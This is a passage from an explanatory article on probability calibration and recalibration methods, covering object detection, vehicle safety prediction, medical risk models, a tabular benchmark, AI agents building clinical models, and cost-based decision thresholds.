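The choice of metric matters at least as much here as for classifiers. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results about whether the same recalibration had helped, so a developer could pick whichever metric gave the best result. They favour two metrics. One compares predicted spread with actual error among predictions of similar spread, and the other combines the width of the intervals with a penalty for low coverage. In an earlier comparison of only four metrics on four synthetic datasets, the preferred metric was the error score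 of Kuleshov and colleagues.

### Detection calibration

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives a class and a confidence, such as "pedestrian, 80%". The confidence has to reflect both whether the class is right and whether the box is in the right place. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), a version of ECE in which the observed rate for each bin is its precision, the share of its detections that are correct. A detection usually counts as correct if the class is right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover. The 2020 study found larger calibration errors near the edges of the image, where a pedestrian walking into view first appears.

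An overlap cut-off of 0.5 discards most of the information about location. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues) gives an example with two cars whose boxes have overlaps of 0.74 and 0.48. D-ECE is lowest when the confidences are 1 and 0, though the second box is only moderately worse than the first. The paper proposes a location-aware error that compares confidence with the overlap itself, so the ideal confidences are 0.74 and 0.48.

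Overlap works badly for very small objects, a problem that *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) examines in infrared drone images of people. Shifting a 40-by-40-pixel box sideways by two pixels leaves an overlap of 0.90, but the same shift reduces the overlap of a 4-by-4 box to 0.33, so the detection counts as wrong.

D-ECE also depends on which detections researchers include. Many studies drop those with a confidence below 0.30. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors and found that the one with the worst D-ECE at that cut-off had the best at 0.70. The data used for recalibration mattered even more. The researchers used isotonic regression to recalibrate a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Fitting the regression to held-out COCO images reduced D-ECE from 12.8% to 1.3%, but fitting it to images from another collection raised D-ECE to 14.2%.

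The biggest safety gap is that these calibration errors cover only the objects a detector reports, so a pedestrian it misses adds nothing to D-ECE. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, the location-aware error sets a class's contribution to zero when there are no detections in that class. A detector that reported no pedestrians would therefore have no calibration error for pedestrians, however many it missed. Kuzucu and colleagues report calibration together with an accuracy measure that counts missed objects.

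*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration separately for class and position in detectors that place 3D boxes on objects around a car. A detection counted as correct if its centre was within 2 metres of the true one. For a camera-based detector, recalibrating each class separately with isotonic regression reduced D-ECE from 8.6% to 3.0%, but reduced the location-aware calibration error only from 27.2% to 22.9%. After recalibration, the confidences agreed fairly well with how often detections were correct, but still poorly with how close the boxes were to the true positions.

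They checked the predicted uncertainty of a box's position using the miscalibration area, which is the average gap between predicted and actual coverage over all confidence levels from 0 to 100%. Rescaling the predicted variances reduced this area from 4.4% to 1.7%. This check also covers only objects that the detector found.

They then corrupted the sensor data in ten ways, at three levels of severity. The recalibrated detector's D-ECE rose from 3.0% to 7.4%, compared with 13.0% without recalibration. Their own method, which also accounts for how unfamiliar each object is, had a slightly lower D-ECE of 7.2%.

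### From camera images to a chance of safety

The probability a model assigns to a command can differ from the probability that the command leads to a good result. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested models that turn images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. They used the average probability of the chosen movements as the model's confidence that the whole task would succeed. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then stalled or got worse. For example, a model can still assign a high probability to the next arm movement after the robot has knocked over a bottle.

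Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict the outcome directly. The input is a series of recent camera images and the controller's commands. In the most elaborate version, the prediction has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses each image into a short code.
2. A forecaster predicts the codes for later moments from the recent ones.
3. An evaluator classifies the predicted future as safe or unsafe and gives a score between 0 and 1.
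4. A recalibration method, fitted on held-out data, turns the score into a probability. The researchers tried seven methods and kept the one with the lowest ECE.

Simpler versions leave out the forecaster and compute a score directly from the images. In an earlier version of the work, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), the example question was whether a racing car would stay on its track for the next five seconds. The formal definition in the 2025 study covers only whether the system is safe at one future step, so a car that leaves the track and returns by that step counts as safe.

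Mao and colleagues used three tasks. In the simulated racing game, the car is safe while it is on the track. In cart pole, a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the system is safe while the pole leans by no more than 6 degrees. The donkey car, a small physical car with a camera, is safe while it stays in the right-hand lane. The results below are for a version that uses a transformer, a type of neural network, as its forecaster.

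| Task | Steps ahead | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing car | 60 | 0.0144 | 0.0008 | 0.0674 | 0.0600 |
| Racing car | 120 | 0.0026 | 0.0032 | 0.2380 | 0.0559 |
| Racing car | 180 | 0.0515 | 0.0002 | 0.2587 | 0.0521 |
| Cart pole | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0026 | 0.2035 | 0.0554 |
| Cart pole | 20 | 0.1426 | 0.0082 | 0.2584 | 0.0617 |
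| Cart pole | 30 | 0.2589 | 0.0111 | 0.2411 | 0.0774 |
| Donkey car | 30 | 0.0661 | 0.0038 | 0.0792 | 0.0544 |
| Donkey car | 60 | 0.1229 | 0.0739 | 0.0887 | 0.0616 |
| Donkey car | 90 | 0.2209 | 0.1455 | 0.0975 | 0.0951 |

Across eight models, recalibration lowered ECE in 71 of 72 combinations of model, task and horizon. The exception, shown in the table, was the racing car at 120 steps. The results were weakest for the physical car, where the predicted chances were still wrong by almost 15 percentage points on average at 90 steps.

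The size of some improvements is doubtful. For the racing car at 120 steps, the Brier score fell by three quarters although ECE was already almost zero. Recalibration could lower it that much only if large errors in opposite directions had cancelled out within the bins. Other results are impossible as printed, because a Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE. For one of the simpler models on cart pole at 30 steps, the reported ECE is 0.739, which squares to 0.546, but the reported Brier score is only 0.190.

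Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to calculate a margin of error for the predicted chances. This method uses the errors on held-out data to set a limit that a new error should rarely exceed. They sorted the held-out predictions into bins of equal size and drew many random samples from each bin. For each sample, they computed the gap between the average predicted chance and the share of cases that were actually safe. The margin of error for a bin is the gap that about 95% of its samples do not exceed. With 999 samples, it would be the 950th smallest gap.

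On test data, the bounds contained the calibration error about 96% of the time for the two simulated tasks and 98.5% for the donkey car, against a target of 95%. The average bound was 0.092 for the racing car, 0.041 for cart pole and 0.063 for the donkey car. A predicted 90% chance of staying on the racing track would typically become a range from 81% to 99%. This range applies to the average of many predictions in the same bin, so the true chance at one particular bend could be far lower.

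The study did not measure any change in crashes or track exits. The predictor's output was never used to steer or brake, unlike in tests where calibrated predictions feed a planner. The study did count how often its models labelled an unsafe situation as safe. For the donkey car at 90 steps, the transformer version made this error in 42% of unsafe situations. These counts are based on safe-or-unsafe labels, and Mao and colleagues did not report whether acting on the recalibrated probabilities would have reduced the errors.

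### Successive frames are not independent

A camera records many frames per second, and consecutive frames are almost identical. If a model misjudges a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, so 1,000 frames can provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate encounters.

The pedestrian example shows how much this matters. With 200 separate pedestrians, a coverage of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76%, which clearly excludes the promised 90%. Now suppose the 200 predictions come from 10 pedestrians with 20 frames each, and that the correlation between two frames of the same pedestrian is 0.5. The data are then worth only about

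200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 19

independent predictions. The interval widens to roughly 49% to 91%, and the model might be calibrated after all.

Dependence between frames can also make a test too easy. If researchers assign frames to the calibration and test sets at random, nearly identical images may end up in both. Mao and colleagues divided their data at random, but state that every data point comes from an independent run. Collecting such data takes much more work with a physical car than in a simulator.

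Splitting the data by time or by whole drive reduces the problem. Beemelmanns and colleagues used the first 40% of their validation data for calibration and the rest for testing. Zollo and Zemel took one confidence value from each attempt at a task, before the robot moved, and computed their error bars by resampling whole attempts. However, each set of 500 attempts covered only ten tasks, so the error bars are a poor guide to calibration on other tasks.

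### The controller changes the data

Calibration data also depend on how the vehicle drove during collection. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) addresses the milder case, in which a new controller takes the vehicle into different situations but the prediction errors in any given situation stay the same. In the earlier example, coverage was 97.5% for pedestrians who walked straight on and 60% for those who turned. If a new route raises the share who turn from 20% to 50%, overall coverage falls from 90% to 79%, even though the model hasn't changed.

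Calibration is harder when people react to the vehicle. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. A car stays outside a circle around a pedestrian's predicted position, so the size of the circle affects how the car drives. The pedestrian responds to the car, which affects how large the circle needs to be. Data from a slow, cautious car might justify a smaller circle, but the car would then pass closer or faster, and the pedestrian might behave differently. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states mathematically that a conformal threshold is valid only for the control policy that produced its calibration data.

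Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the policy in steps. They start with a circle large enough to be safe, drive repeatedly under that policy, and record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. Before each policy change, they add a margin to the new radius, proportional to the size of the change and to a limit on how strongly a pedestrian can respond to it. This gives a guarantee for every round of driving, but only if the limit is right. The limit can be calculated for a simulated pedestrian but would have to be assumed for real ones.

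Other methods keep adjusting the threshold while the system runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one recent method of this kind guarantees only the long-run average coverage. With an average of 90%, most of the misses could occur at the same busy junction.

A model's risk predictions can become miscalibrated when engineers use them to prevent the errors it predicts. Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance that a car will leave the track at each of 100 moments, and under the original controller the car leaves it 30 times. Engineers then make the car slow down whenever the predicted chance is above 20%, and it leaves the track only 5 times in 100 such moments. On the new data, the model overstates the risk by 25 percentage points. If the engineers recalibrated it to predict 5%, the car would stop slowing down and would leave the track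 as often as before. In a simulator, they can replay the same 100 moments with and without the slowing, but on a road they can observe each moment only once.

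## Recalibrating a model and testing the improvement

Recalibration replaces each probability p from a trained model with an adjusted probability g(p). Developers fit the function g to held-out cases with known outcomes, without changing the model. If the model gives a group of held-out patients a 20% probability of disease and 8% of them had it, g should turn 20% into about 8%.

The recalibration function g takes only the model's probability as input, so two patients with the same prediction before recalibration still have the same prediction afterwards. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the expected value of any proper score into miscalibration, grouping loss and the uncertainty that remains even with all the data about a patient. The paper shows that recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration,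 so developers have to change the model to reduce grouping loss.

### Five ways to fit the adjustment

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration use formulas with a few parameters, which developers usually choose to minimise the log loss on the held-out cases. Log loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it has no upper limit and is infinite if the model gave 0% to an event that happened.

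Temperature scaling has one parameter, the temperature T. A neural network produces a raw score z_k for each class k, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by T before converting them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and found it the simplest of the methods they compared and often the most effective. With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, so a prediction of 50% stays at 50%, and all others move towards 50% if T is above 1 or away from it if T is below 1.

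This is a problem for the 1,000 patients from the earlier example, where the model understated the low-risk group's risk and overstated the middle group's. The best T, 1.10, raises the low-risk group's prediction from 2% to 2.8%, but it also raises the middle group's from 20% to 22%, although only 8% of that group had the disease. Another weakness is that temperature scaling typically lowers the model's confidence whether or not its prediction is right (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022, *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*).

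Platt scaling adds a second parameter:

log-odds of the adjusted prediction = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Platt scaling corrects predictions using the line that defines the calibration intercept and slope. Temperature scaling of a two-class model is the special case without the constant term (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Platt scaling can correct the total number of predicted events, but it can't fit a curved relationship. According to *Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017), it suits models whose raw scores are normally distributed within each class.

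Some software fits the line to p itself instead of its log-odds. This can worsen a model that was already calibrated, because no choice of a and b would leave predictions of 2%, 20% and 60% all unchanged.

Beta calibration has three parameters:

log-odds of the adjusted prediction = c + u × log(p) − v × log(1 − p)

with u and v at least 0. Near p = 0 the adjustment depends mostly on u, and near p = 1 mostly on v, so beta calibration can correct low and high predictions by different amounts. If u and v are equal it becomes Platt scaling, and with u = v = 1 and c = 0 it changes nothing. Kull and colleagues found it better than logistic calibration for two older kinds of classifier, naive Bayes and AdaBoost, and just as easy to fit. It is still a smooth curve, though, and can't follow an irregular one.

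Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower risk, and fits a step function with as many steps as the data support. Take five patients in order of increasing predicted risk, with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means ill. The method starts with these outcomes as its estimates. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it pools the patients behind both and gives them all their average outcome, repeating this until the estimates never fall. The result is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. The lowest and highest steps, 0% and 100%, each depend on a single patient. This is the overfitting on small datasets that Kull and colleagues warn about, and a single new patient who was given the 100% estimate but was healthy would make the log loss infinite.

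Venn–Abers prediction softens these extremes. For each new patient, it adds the patient to the held-out data and fits isotonic regression twice, first as if the patient were healthy and then as if the patient were ill. This gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, and a wide gap between them means that there were few comparable cases. To get a single prediction, users often combine them as

p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

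If all ten held-out patients with the new patient's score were ill, isotonic regression predicts a 100% chance of illness. Venn–Abers gives two probabilities, 91% (10/11) and 100%, which combine to 92%.

The theorem guarantees only that whichever of the two probabilities matches the patient's eventual outcome is calibrated, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) overstate this in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* when they write that the interval between the two is guaranteed to contain the true probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add that combining the pair into one number may lose the guarantee.

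The five methods give these results when fitted to the 1,000 patients:

| Method | Parameters | 2% becomes | 20% becomes | 60% becomes | ECE on the same patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 0 | 2% | 20% | 60% | 0.053 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 2.8% | 22% | 59% | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 3.2% | 15% | 37% | 0.028 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 4% | 8% | 45% | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | No fixed number | 4% | 8% | 45% | 0 |
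| Venn–Abers | No fixed number | 4.1% | 8.4% | 45.1% | 0.002 |

The zeros mean little because, with only three distinct predictions, beta calibration and isotonic regression can copy the observed rates exactly, including whatever part of them is due to chance. If a developer copied the rates from one sample of 1,000 patients and tested the result on another, the average ECE would be about 0.016.

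### What happens to the ranking

A strictly increasing adjustment keeps the patients' predictions in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing for two classes. Platt scaling is strictly increasing if b is positive, and beta calibration is strictly increasing unless u and v are both zero.

Decisions can still change, because a fixed threshold can fall at a different point in the ranking after recalibration. With a threshold of 40%, a clinic would flag the 100 high-risk patients before Platt scaling and nobody afterwards. It could restore its earlier decisions by lowering the threshold to match the new probabilities.

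Isotonic regression can give different predictions the same value, which creates ties. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that this kind of adjustment leaves the AUC unchanged except for the effect of ties. For the five patients, the AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.83 because two wrongly ordered pairs become ties, which each count as half correct. That improvement is also an artefact of testing on the data used to fit the adjustment.

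Temperature scaling leaves each case's top class unchanged, because dividing all its raw scores by the same positive number T keeps them in order, so accuracy stays the same. With more than two classes, however, the ranking of different cases by confidence can change. Suppose a model gives one image probabilities of 51%, 49% and almost 0%, and another image 63%, 18.5% and 18.5%. With T = 2, the top probabilities become about 50% and 48%. The second image's prediction was the more confident of the two and is now the less confident, so staff who check the least confident predictions first would now check it before the other.

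### A before-and-after test

A sound test needs three separate sets of cases: one to train the model, one to fit the adjustment and one to compare the original and adjusted models. All the records of one patient, or all the frames of one drive, belong in the same set.

Both versions should make predictions for the same test cases, so that the developer can compare them case by case. One way to do this is to draw 1,000 patients at random from the 1,000 in the test set, with replacement, so some can appear more than once. The developer computes the difference between the two versions' scores on that draw, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval for the improvement.

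Testing both versions of a model on the same patients (pairing) measures the improvement much more precisely. Suppose a developer fits an adjustment to other data and tests it on the 1,000 patients, with adjusted risks of 4%, 8% and 45%. The Brier score falls from 0.0718 to 0.0664, an improvement of 0.0054, with a paired interval of about 0.002 to 0.009. Testing each version on a separate sample of 1,000 patients would have given an interval of about −0.011 to 0.022, which leaves open whether recalibration helped. The paired interval is narrower because a low-risk patient who turns out to be ill adds almost the same amount to both scores, so the difference between them barely changes. The paired interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the adjustment. To include it, the developer would also have to resample the calibration data and refit the adjustment each time.

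No single metric is enough to test a recalibrated model. Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked 21 classifiers by a close relative of ECE, and one that predicts the overall event rate for everyone had the best average rank. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) found that choosing tree-based models by calibration metrics could noticeably reduce their performance. A proper score, the AUC and a reliability diagram would reveal most such problems.

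Overall results can also hide a group for which recalibration made predictions worse. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 men and 100 women, and 20 of the men and 10 of the women have the disease. The overall rate is 15%, so recalibration lowers every prediction to 15% and ECE falls from 0.05 to zero. But the men's predictions, which were right before, now understate their risk by a quarter. Separate results for men and women would show this.

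### Why the Brier score measures the improvement better

A one-to-one adjustment changes only the reliability part of the Brier score. It gives each group of patients a new prediction but doesn't split or merge any groups, so the other two parts, resolution and uncertainty, stay the same. Any change in the expected Brier score is therefore a change in miscalibration.

*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) proves this for proper scores in general. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) proves a version that holds separately at each predicted probability. The result is useful because nobody can measure the reliability term without bias, but the average Brier score is unbiased however small the test set is, so the difference between two Brier scores gives an unbiased estimate of the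 change in the reliability term.

ECE does not have this property. Its upward bias is larger for a well-calibrated model than for a badly calibrated one, which makes the improvement from recalibration look smaller than it is. Suppose an adjustment is exactly right for the example's three groups, and a developer tests it on 100 patients, with 70, 20 and 10 in the groups. ECE would average about 0.059 before recalibration and 0.036 after it. The apparent improvement of 0.023 is less than half the true improvement of 0.053.

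Gruber and Buettner saw the same pattern with image classifiers. They recalibrated the models once and then varied only the size of the test set. The apparent improvement grew with the test set for ECE and most other estimators. With few test images, recalibration appeared to have made the model worse by some of these measures. The improvement estimated from the Brier score was stable across test set sizes.

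Kängsepp and colleagues show that computing ECE amounts to fitting a recalibration map to the test data. The map adds a separate constant to the predictions in each bin. With many bins it fits chance variation, and with few bins it misses real errors, so they suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, as with any other fitted model.

The Brier method is also subject to chance variation. With 100 patients, the standard error of the difference in the example would be about 0.0056, slightly more than the improvement. And if isotonic regression merges groups with different event rates, the change in Brier score combines the better calibration with the loss of resolution, so it still shows whether the predictions got better overall but doesn't isolate the change in calibration.

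### A benchmark on tabular data

In January 2026, Manokhin and Grønhaug published a large comparison of recalibration methods for tabular data, such as medical records and loan applications. They used 21 classifiers and 30 two-class tasks from TabArena, a public collection of datasets. They split each task's data into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using the other four for training. They held out some of the training data to fit the recalibration methods. They tested the four methods below and Pearsonify, a recent software package.

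| Method | Average change in log loss | Log loss improved in | Average change in Brier score | Brier score improved in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% of cases | −4.1% | 54.2% of cases |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% | 57.5% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | Improved | Not stated |
| Isotonic regression | Slightly worse | Not stated | −3.7% | 52.5% |

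Pearsonify made both scores worse on average. Even the most consistent method, beta calibration, failed to improve the log loss in about a third of cases and the Brier score in more than 40%. The averages look better than these failure rates because a few badly calibrated models improved a lot. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score but not the log loss, as we would expect from its steps at 0% and 100%.

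The benefit of recalibration depended mostly on the classifier. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method, but worsened CatBoost's log loss. CatBoost, TabICL and the Explainable Boosting Machine were among the best models without recalibration and seldom gained from it. A developer with a strong model should therefore test recalibration, because it could make the model worse.

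Accuracy hardly changed. Every method except Pearsonify raised it on average, but by at most 0.008%. The AUC rose by 0.062% with beta calibration and fell by less than 1% with the others. Venn–Abers more than doubled the computing time per prediction, which could matter for software that makes many decisions a second.

Some of the harm may come from the smaller training set rather than the adjustments, because part of the recalibrated models' training data went into the calibration set. Platt scaling with a positive b can't change the AUC, so the smaller training set probably caused the drop in AUC that came with it. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge this problem. They also did no significance tests, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

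### When AI agents build the model

AI agents now build medical prediction models with little human help, and the objective in their instructions affects calibration. In October 2026, Zhou, Zou and colleagues gave four agents 15 medical prediction tasks from 10 datasets (*Auto-MD-bench*). For most tasks, the stated objective rewarded ranking alone. The two best agents, Codex and Autoresearch, scored higher than simple baseline models (0.517 and 0.518 against 0.487), but their average ECE was about three times as high (0.086 and 0.075 against 0.027).

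Two practices explain most of the gap. In 14% of the valid runs, the agents averaged the ranks from several models and submitted them as probabilities, and these runs account for 75% of the excess error. Using ranks doesn't hurt the AUC, but they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about 50%. In a task where 11% of hospital stays led to readmission, that alone makes ECE at least 0.39. In another 9% of runs, the agents gave the rarer outcome extra weight in training and didn't recalibrate afterwards. The extra weight inflates that outcome's predicted probability. Runs with this weighting had an average ECE of 0.160 without recalibration and 0.008 with it.

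Zhou and colleagues then changed the stated objective for the readmission task, with three runs per agent:

| Stated objective | Mean AUC (standard deviation) | Mean ECE (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.676 (0.023) | 0.172 (0.211) |
| Brier score | 0.640 (0.107) | 0.061 (0.157) |
| AUC and ECE | 0.683 (0.016) | 0.016 (0.023) |

Adding ECE to the objective cut the mean ECE by 91% at a similar AUC, and neither of the two harmful practices occurred. However, the standard deviations show that the original results were uneven. With the AUC objective, one agent, AIDE, had an average ECE of 0.440, and its three runs made up about 70% of the total error. Autoresearch already had an ECE of 0.005 with that objective. The new objective probably helped mainly by preventing a few very poorly calibrated models.

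The Brier score did worse as an objective than theory would suggest. Its large standard deviations suggest that one or two runs failed, and a result from about a dozen runs on a single dataset isn't good evidence against it. The agents checked subgroup performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid runs.

### Disputed labels

Every test so far relies on knowing the outcome, but for many images the recorded "outcome" is the majority opinion of several experts. If seven of ten dermatologists call a mole benign and three call it malignant, its label in the dataset is "benign", and a prediction of 100% benign scores best against that label.

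Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that the choice of labels can reverse a result. In their artificial dataset, two groups of points had clear labels, and in a third, annotators chose one class 70% of the time and another 30%. After they fitted temperature scaling to the majority labels, ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% against those labels but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against individual annotators' labels. The majority label in the disputed group was always the same, so fitting gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the model more confident about the cases on which people disagreed.

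The effect was milder with real photographs. For small images, each labelled by about 51 people, temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the error against individual labels only from 4.97% to 4.29%. Fitting T to the full spread of labels reduced it to 1.51%. A single randomly chosen label per image worked about as well as the full spread, so a hospital wouldn't need a panel to label each calibration image. For skin lesions, the errors were 25.9% before recalibration, 18.7% with majority labels and 9.8% with the full spread. But the dermatologists in that test were simulated, and their level of disagreement depended on the type of lesion, not on the particular image.

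The share of experts who diagnose a disease is also different from the chance that the patient has it. Three in ten dermatologists may call a mole malignant even though biopsies would show that almost all such moles are benign. Biopsy results or later follow-up, where available, are better labels for recalibrating a model's estimates of cancer risk.

### Changing populations

An adjustment fitted to one population can make predictions worse in another, where the model's errors may be different. Suppose a second hospital uses the model from the 1,000-patient example, and the original predictions of 2%, 20% and 60% are correct there. The adjustment that lowered ECE from 0.053 to zero at the first hospital would raise it from zero to 0.053 at the second. Doctors there would see a risk of 8% for patients whose real risk is 20%. In a similar case, when Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the adjustment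 for their object detector to images from another collection, the detector's calibration error rose above its original level.

A random split of one hospital's records can't reveal this, because the calibration and test patients come from the same population. A better test uses patients from a later period or another hospital, ideally the one that will use the model. Auto-MD-bench includes such tests, and its results are another reason to report more than ECE. On a task that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the simple baseline models scored 0.381 when trained on data from both hospitals. The score fell to 0.199 when they were trained on one hospital's data and tested on the other's. ECE rose only from 0.014 to 0.021, so a developer who checked only calibration would have had little warning that the alarms had become much less useful.

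## When a better probability changes a decision

Recalibrating a model can affect a patient only if it changes a decision. In a clinic that acts on a threshold, this happens only when a patient's probability crosses the threshold. The best threshold depends on how much harm misses and false alarms cause, so the benefit of recalibration also depends on those harms.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a patient's true risk of disease is q. If the clinic refers the patient, the referral is a false alarm with probability 1 − q. If it doesn't, it misses the disease with probability q. Referral is the cheaper choice on average, or at least no dearer, when

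(1 − q) × cost of a false alarm ≤ q × cost of a miss

Solving for q gives q ≥ t, where

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/20, or 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, t is 50%.

The cost of a miss is the harm that acting would have prevented, which can be less than the total harm of the disease. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote a set of values for colorectal cancer: −100 for a cancer that doctors fail to detect, −11 for one they detect, −1 for a needless procedure and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. A miss therefore costs 100 − 11 = 89 and a false alarm costs 1, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%. (Net benefit, a measure common in medicine, weights the two errors by the same ratio.)

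The formula applies to the true risk, but the clinic has only the model's prediction. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows that a user can treat calibrated predictions as if they were true risks. No other rule based on the predictions alone has a lower expected loss, whatever the user's losses are. Only calibrated predictions have this property. In the paper's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9, so it makes sense to take an umbrella whenever a calibrated forecast gives at least a 10% chance of rain.

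### The cost of a miscalibrated probability

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculate how much a miscalibrated prediction costs. Suppose the model predicts p for a group of patients, and the disease occurs in a share c of them. If p and c are on the same side of t, the regret from miscalibration is zero. Otherwise,

regret per patient = (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) × |c − t|

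Regret here means the expected cost beyond that of the best rule that uses only the model's predictions. The formula follows from the comparison above. If the clinic refers a group that it shouldn't, the expected cost per patient is (1 − c) × the cost of a false alarm, instead of c × the cost of a miss. The difference is (t − c) × (the cost of a false alarm + the cost of a miss).

The size of the calibration error, |c − p|, does not appear in the formula. With a 10% threshold, predicting 60% for a group whose rate is 11% causes no regret, because the clinic refers the group either way. Predicting 9% for the same group does cause regret, although it is wrong by only 2 points.

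For the 1,000 patients from the earlier example, full recalibration changes the predictions of 2%, 20% and 60% to the observed rates of 4%, 8% and 45%. The table shows the effect at four thresholds, with a false alarm counted as a loss of 1.

| Threshold | Cost of a miss | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 32.3 | Fall by 28 (28 to 0) | Rise by 672 (239 to 911) | 1,144 to 911 |
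| 10% | 9 | Rise by 16 (28 to 44) | Fall by 184 (239 to 55) | 491 to 451 |
| 30% | 2.3 | Stay at 44 | Stay at 55 | Stays at 158 |
| 50% | 1 | Rise by 45 (44 to 89) | Fall by 55 (55 to 0) | 99 to 89 |

At a 3% threshold, the clinic starts to refer the 700 low-risk patients, because their probability rises from 2% to 4%. At 10%, it stops referring the 200 patients in the middle group. The regret formula gives a saving of 200 × 10 × 0.02 = 40, the same as in the table. At 50%, it stops referring the 100 high-risk patients and so refers nobody.

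Recalibration doesn't raise the expected cost at any of the four thresholds, but it increases the number of misses at two of them. At the 10% threshold, a developer could correctly report that recalibration had cut the expected cost by 8%, even though 16 more patients went home with undetected disease.

Decisions change only if the threshold lies between a group's old and new probabilities, which means between 2% and 4%, between 8% and 20%, or between 45% and 60%. These ranges cover 29 of the 100 percentage points, so at most thresholds no decision would change.

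Recalibration is guaranteed not to raise costs only if two conditions hold. One is that the threshold reflects the real costs. Suppose the clinic refers at 10%, but a miss is really 19 times as costly as a false alarm, so it should refer at 5%. Recalibration still adds 16 misses and removes 184 false alarms, but the total cost now rises by 16 × 19 − 184 = 120, because the overstated risks had partly made up for the high threshold.

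The other condition is that the new probabilities are right. The 95% interval for the middle group's observed rate, 5.0% to 12.6%, excludes the original prediction of 20% but includes the threshold of 10%. The data can therefore be good evidence that the prediction is wrong but only weak evidence that the decision should change. If the true rate were 12%, the clinic would be wrong to stop referring these patients, and recalibration would have raised the expected cost by 40. The same problem arises at the thresholds of 3% and 50%, which also lie inside the intervals for the groups they affect.

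### Moving the threshold instead

Instead of recalibrating, a clinic with a threshold of 10% could keep the model's original predictions and refer patients only at 30% or above. It would refer the same 100 patients. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this works in general if the observed rate never falls as the prediction rises. The right threshold for the original predictions is the point where the calibration curve reaches the clinic's intended threshold, here 10%. Finding that point takes as much data as recalibrating, because both require held-out cases with known outcomes.

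But moving a threshold corrects only one decision. If the clinic uses the same model to order a blood test at 3%, a scan at 10% and an operation at 50%, it has to move each threshold separately, for example to 2%, 30% and 70% on the original predictions. Recalibration corrects all three decisions at once. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that regret from miscalibration is zero at every threshold only if the model is calibrated. If p and c differ, a user whose threshold is halfway between them will make the wrong decision.

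Moving the threshold also fails if the calibration curve goes down somewhere. Suppose the middle group's rate were 3%, below the low-risk group's 4%. With t at 3.5%, the clinic should refer the patients with predictions of 2% and 60% but not those with 20%, and no single threshold can do that. Replacing each prediction with its observed rate would work, but isotonic regression would pool the low-risk and middle groups at 3.8%, and the clinic would refer everyone.

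### When nobody knows the direction of the error

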